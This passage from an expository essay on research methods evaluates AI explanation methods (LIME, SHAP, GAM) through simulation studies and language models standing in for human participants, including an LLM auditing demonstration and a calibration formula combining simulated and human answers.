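Chen and colleagues compared the algorithms with online workers, 20 per condition, on two questions about a model. They tested whether each could tell if raising a particular feature would raise the model's output, and if the training data contained an error that replaced some people's real ages with the average age. A generalised additive model (GAM) is simple enough to show the effect of each feature as a curve.

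| Question | Information shown | Algorithm's accuracy | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of raising a feature | LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% |
| | SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| | GAM | 63.5% | 45.7% |
| | No explanation | 60.3% | 48.6% |
| Error in the training data | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% |
| | GAM | 100% | 64.4% |
| | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| | Prediction only | 67.3% | 40.7% |

The algorithms correctly predicted that LIME would help people most with one question, and SHAP and GAM with the other. Generalising from a study of only one question would have led to the wrong conclusion about the other.

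The simulation was much less accurate in other respects. People scored about 12 to 36 points lower than the algorithms. On the first question, the algorithm did worst with no explanation, but people did slightly better with none than with SHAP or GAM (the differences were not significant). SHAP may even have misled people, because the 95% interval for their accuracy was about 35% to 48%, below the 50% expected from guessing if the two answers were equally common. A positive SHAP score doesn't mean that raising the feature will raise the output. An algorithm trained on the right answers can learn this, but a person may assume that it does.

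Chen and colleagues say that only large differences between algorithms are likely to hold for people. Guo and colleagues point out that the method could also reject explanations, such as a general warning that a model is unreliable, that help only by changing how people use other information.

### Language models as participants

A language model can stand in for a participant without special training. Researchers describe the task and ask the model to decide, rate or predict as a person would. Guo and colleagues did this in a demonstration of model auditing. They trained one small language model on toxic comments and another on non-toxic ones. The auditor saw a text from one of these models and judged whether it came from the toxic one. The explanations listed one to five patterns in the model's internal activity, each with a short description.

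The auditor was Qwen3-14B, an open language model. One or two patterns did not change its accuracy, but five raised it by 4 points (95% interval 3 to 5). Guo and colleagues calculated that three patterns already contained nearly all the useful information, and concluded that the auditor was not using it fully. They suggest interventions such as training.

That conclusion applies only to Qwen3-14B, because no people took part. Qwen3-14B also wrote the descriptions of the patterns, and it may understand its own wording better than a human auditor would. The narrow interval doesn't account for either problem, or for how the result might change with other models, since the task involved telling only two apart. The demonstration shows how to apply the framework to auditing, but the 4 points are not evidence about human auditors.

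Early evidence was mixed on whether language models respond as people do. Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*, had seven models repeat a 2023 study of counterfactual and causal explanations. The best two reproduced six of its nine statistical conclusions. Models did best at predicting the AI's output and worst at reporting confidence.

More recent tests cover more studies and newer models. Kenny and colleagues tested 14 models as stand-ins for human participants and found an average rank correlation of 0.65 with human results. The correlation varied with the purpose of the explanation, averaging 0.76 for ratings of film recommendations but 0.51 for people's willingness to follow advice after a loan rejection. Stronger models were not reliably better stand-ins, since GPT-5 mini averaged 0.88 and Claude 4.8 Opus 0.61.

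Kenny and colleagues' test of decision-making, with an average of 0.67, is the most relevant to a bank, but its baseline was no AI, so it can't show whether models reproduce the added effect of an explanation. The figure also comes only from an income task. A second task, guessing professions from biographies, was moved to an appendix. The models were so accurate on that task without help that explanations could improve their answers very little. This problem will probably get worse as models improve, because a model that doesn't need help is a poor substitute for a person who does.

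Running more simulations doesn't solve this. Kenny and colleagues found that 100 runs were enough to recover 93% of the pairwise orderings from their full data. But the models produced those orderings, so the figure is evidence that the simulations were consistent, not that they matched people.

Hullman and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Cui and colleagues used language models to repeat 156 psychology and management experiments. The models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects that were significant in people, but also found significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where people had shown none. If a single model had both rates, a significant result from it would be almost no help in predicting whether people would show the effect. This matters a lot for research on explanations because their average added effect is close to zero.

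Hullman and colleagues also report that simulated answers tend to vary less than human ones, which inflates standardised effects. *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (2026) cites evidence that simulated answers change with the wording of the prompt and the order of the options. Gröner and Chiou (2026) tested a different kind of task in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* and found that GPT-4o did not accurately simulate the behaviour of 30 people.

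Simulations can still help improve a study before people take part. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) describes how researchers can read models' reasoning to find survey questions that different groups might misinterpret. Checking a false alarm takes the researcher a few minutes, so the models don't have to match people closely.

Researchers can also combine simulated answers with human ones. In the simplest version of what Hullman and colleagues call statistical calibration, a model answers a large number of questions, people answer a random subset of them, and the estimate is

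average simulated answer + average of (human answer − simulated answer),

where the second average covers only the questions that both answered. The correction removes the model's average bias, however large it is. The gain in precision depends on how well the model predicts individual answers. If human and simulated answers vary equally and have a correlation of 0.75, and simulated answers are plentiful, 100 human answers become as informative as 200. At a correlation of 0.5 there is no gain, and below that the simple version is worse than using the human answers alone. (More elaborate versions avoid this by giving poor simulations less weight.)

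Calibration still requires people from the target population. A bank could use it to run a study with fewer credit officers, but not to replace all of them with online workers and a language model.

### Testing each use or looking for general knowledge

Testing explanations separately for every use would be too expensive, even though it is the safe course if their effects depend on the task, the people and the setting. Testing four types of explanation for 20 uses, with two groups of people each, would take 160 experiments. If each needed the 3,900 people required to detect an average effect reliably, the total would be 624,000 people. Another objection is that the results would apply only to the uses tested and would not provide general knowledge.

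The mechanism behind an effect may still carry over when the effect's size does not. In the earlier example, an explanation made both novices and experts follow more of the AI's advice, but this raised the novices' accuracy by 6 points and lowered the experts' by 2. A bank that knows how often its AI is right, and how much of the correct advice its officers already follow, could estimate from its own records whether an explanation would raise or lower their accuracy, without running a full experiment. Gelman mentions a related proposal for meta-analyses to estimate how effects change with study conditions instead of only averaging them. Crossed experiments are useful for this because they vary the conditions deliberately.

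The reply works only if the mechanism also operates in the new setting, and it may not. The payment-fraud analysts, for example, made similar decisions with and without explanations, so a forecast that assumed explanations increase compliance could have been wrong for them. Researchers can test a proposed mechanism by using it to predict the result of a study in a new setting before running the study. If such predictions are no more accurate than assuming the average gain of about 1 point, the bank will have to test its own officers anyway.
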